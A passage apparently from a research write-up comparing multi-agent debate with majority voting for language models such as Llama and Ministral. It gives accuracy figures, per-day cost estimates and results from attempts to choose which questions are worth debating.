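| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differed, debate rarely did harm, because there was seldom a right answer to lose. But on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped, at least two samples had agreed on a wrong answer. A rule that starts a debate only when samples disagree would miss most of these, and debating every question on which samples agreed would do slightly more harm than good. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly.

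Debating only when all three samples differed raised accuracy to 45.0 percent for Llama and 50.7 percent for Ministral. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points above the better of always voting and always debating, but either difference could be due to chance. For 10,000 questions a day, Llama would cost $13.26 with voting and $31.94 with debate. Voting on every question and debating a quarter of them would cost about $21. Hu and colleagues give $16.19, but they seem to have counted too few calls.

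They also calculate that a perfect selector, which used a single answer, a vote or a debate depending on which would be right, would beat the best fixed method by about 14 points for both models. Part of this gap is probably luck that no selector could predict, since running the same vote twice and keeping whichever result was right would also raise the score.

Other signals have not worked much better. In the SVR-MAD experiments, a competing method skipped the debate whenever a model was confident in its first answer. With GPT-OSS-120B on Olympiad problems, it scored 38.7 percent, four points below SVR-MAD, and used slightly more tokens. Hu's group asked Llama for one reason its answer might be wrong, and whether to change or keep it. On the 127 questions where its samples had all agreed, Llama chose to change its answer every time, including the 66 times it had been right. The wording of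 the request may have caused this, but the replies did not help identify which questions were worth debating.
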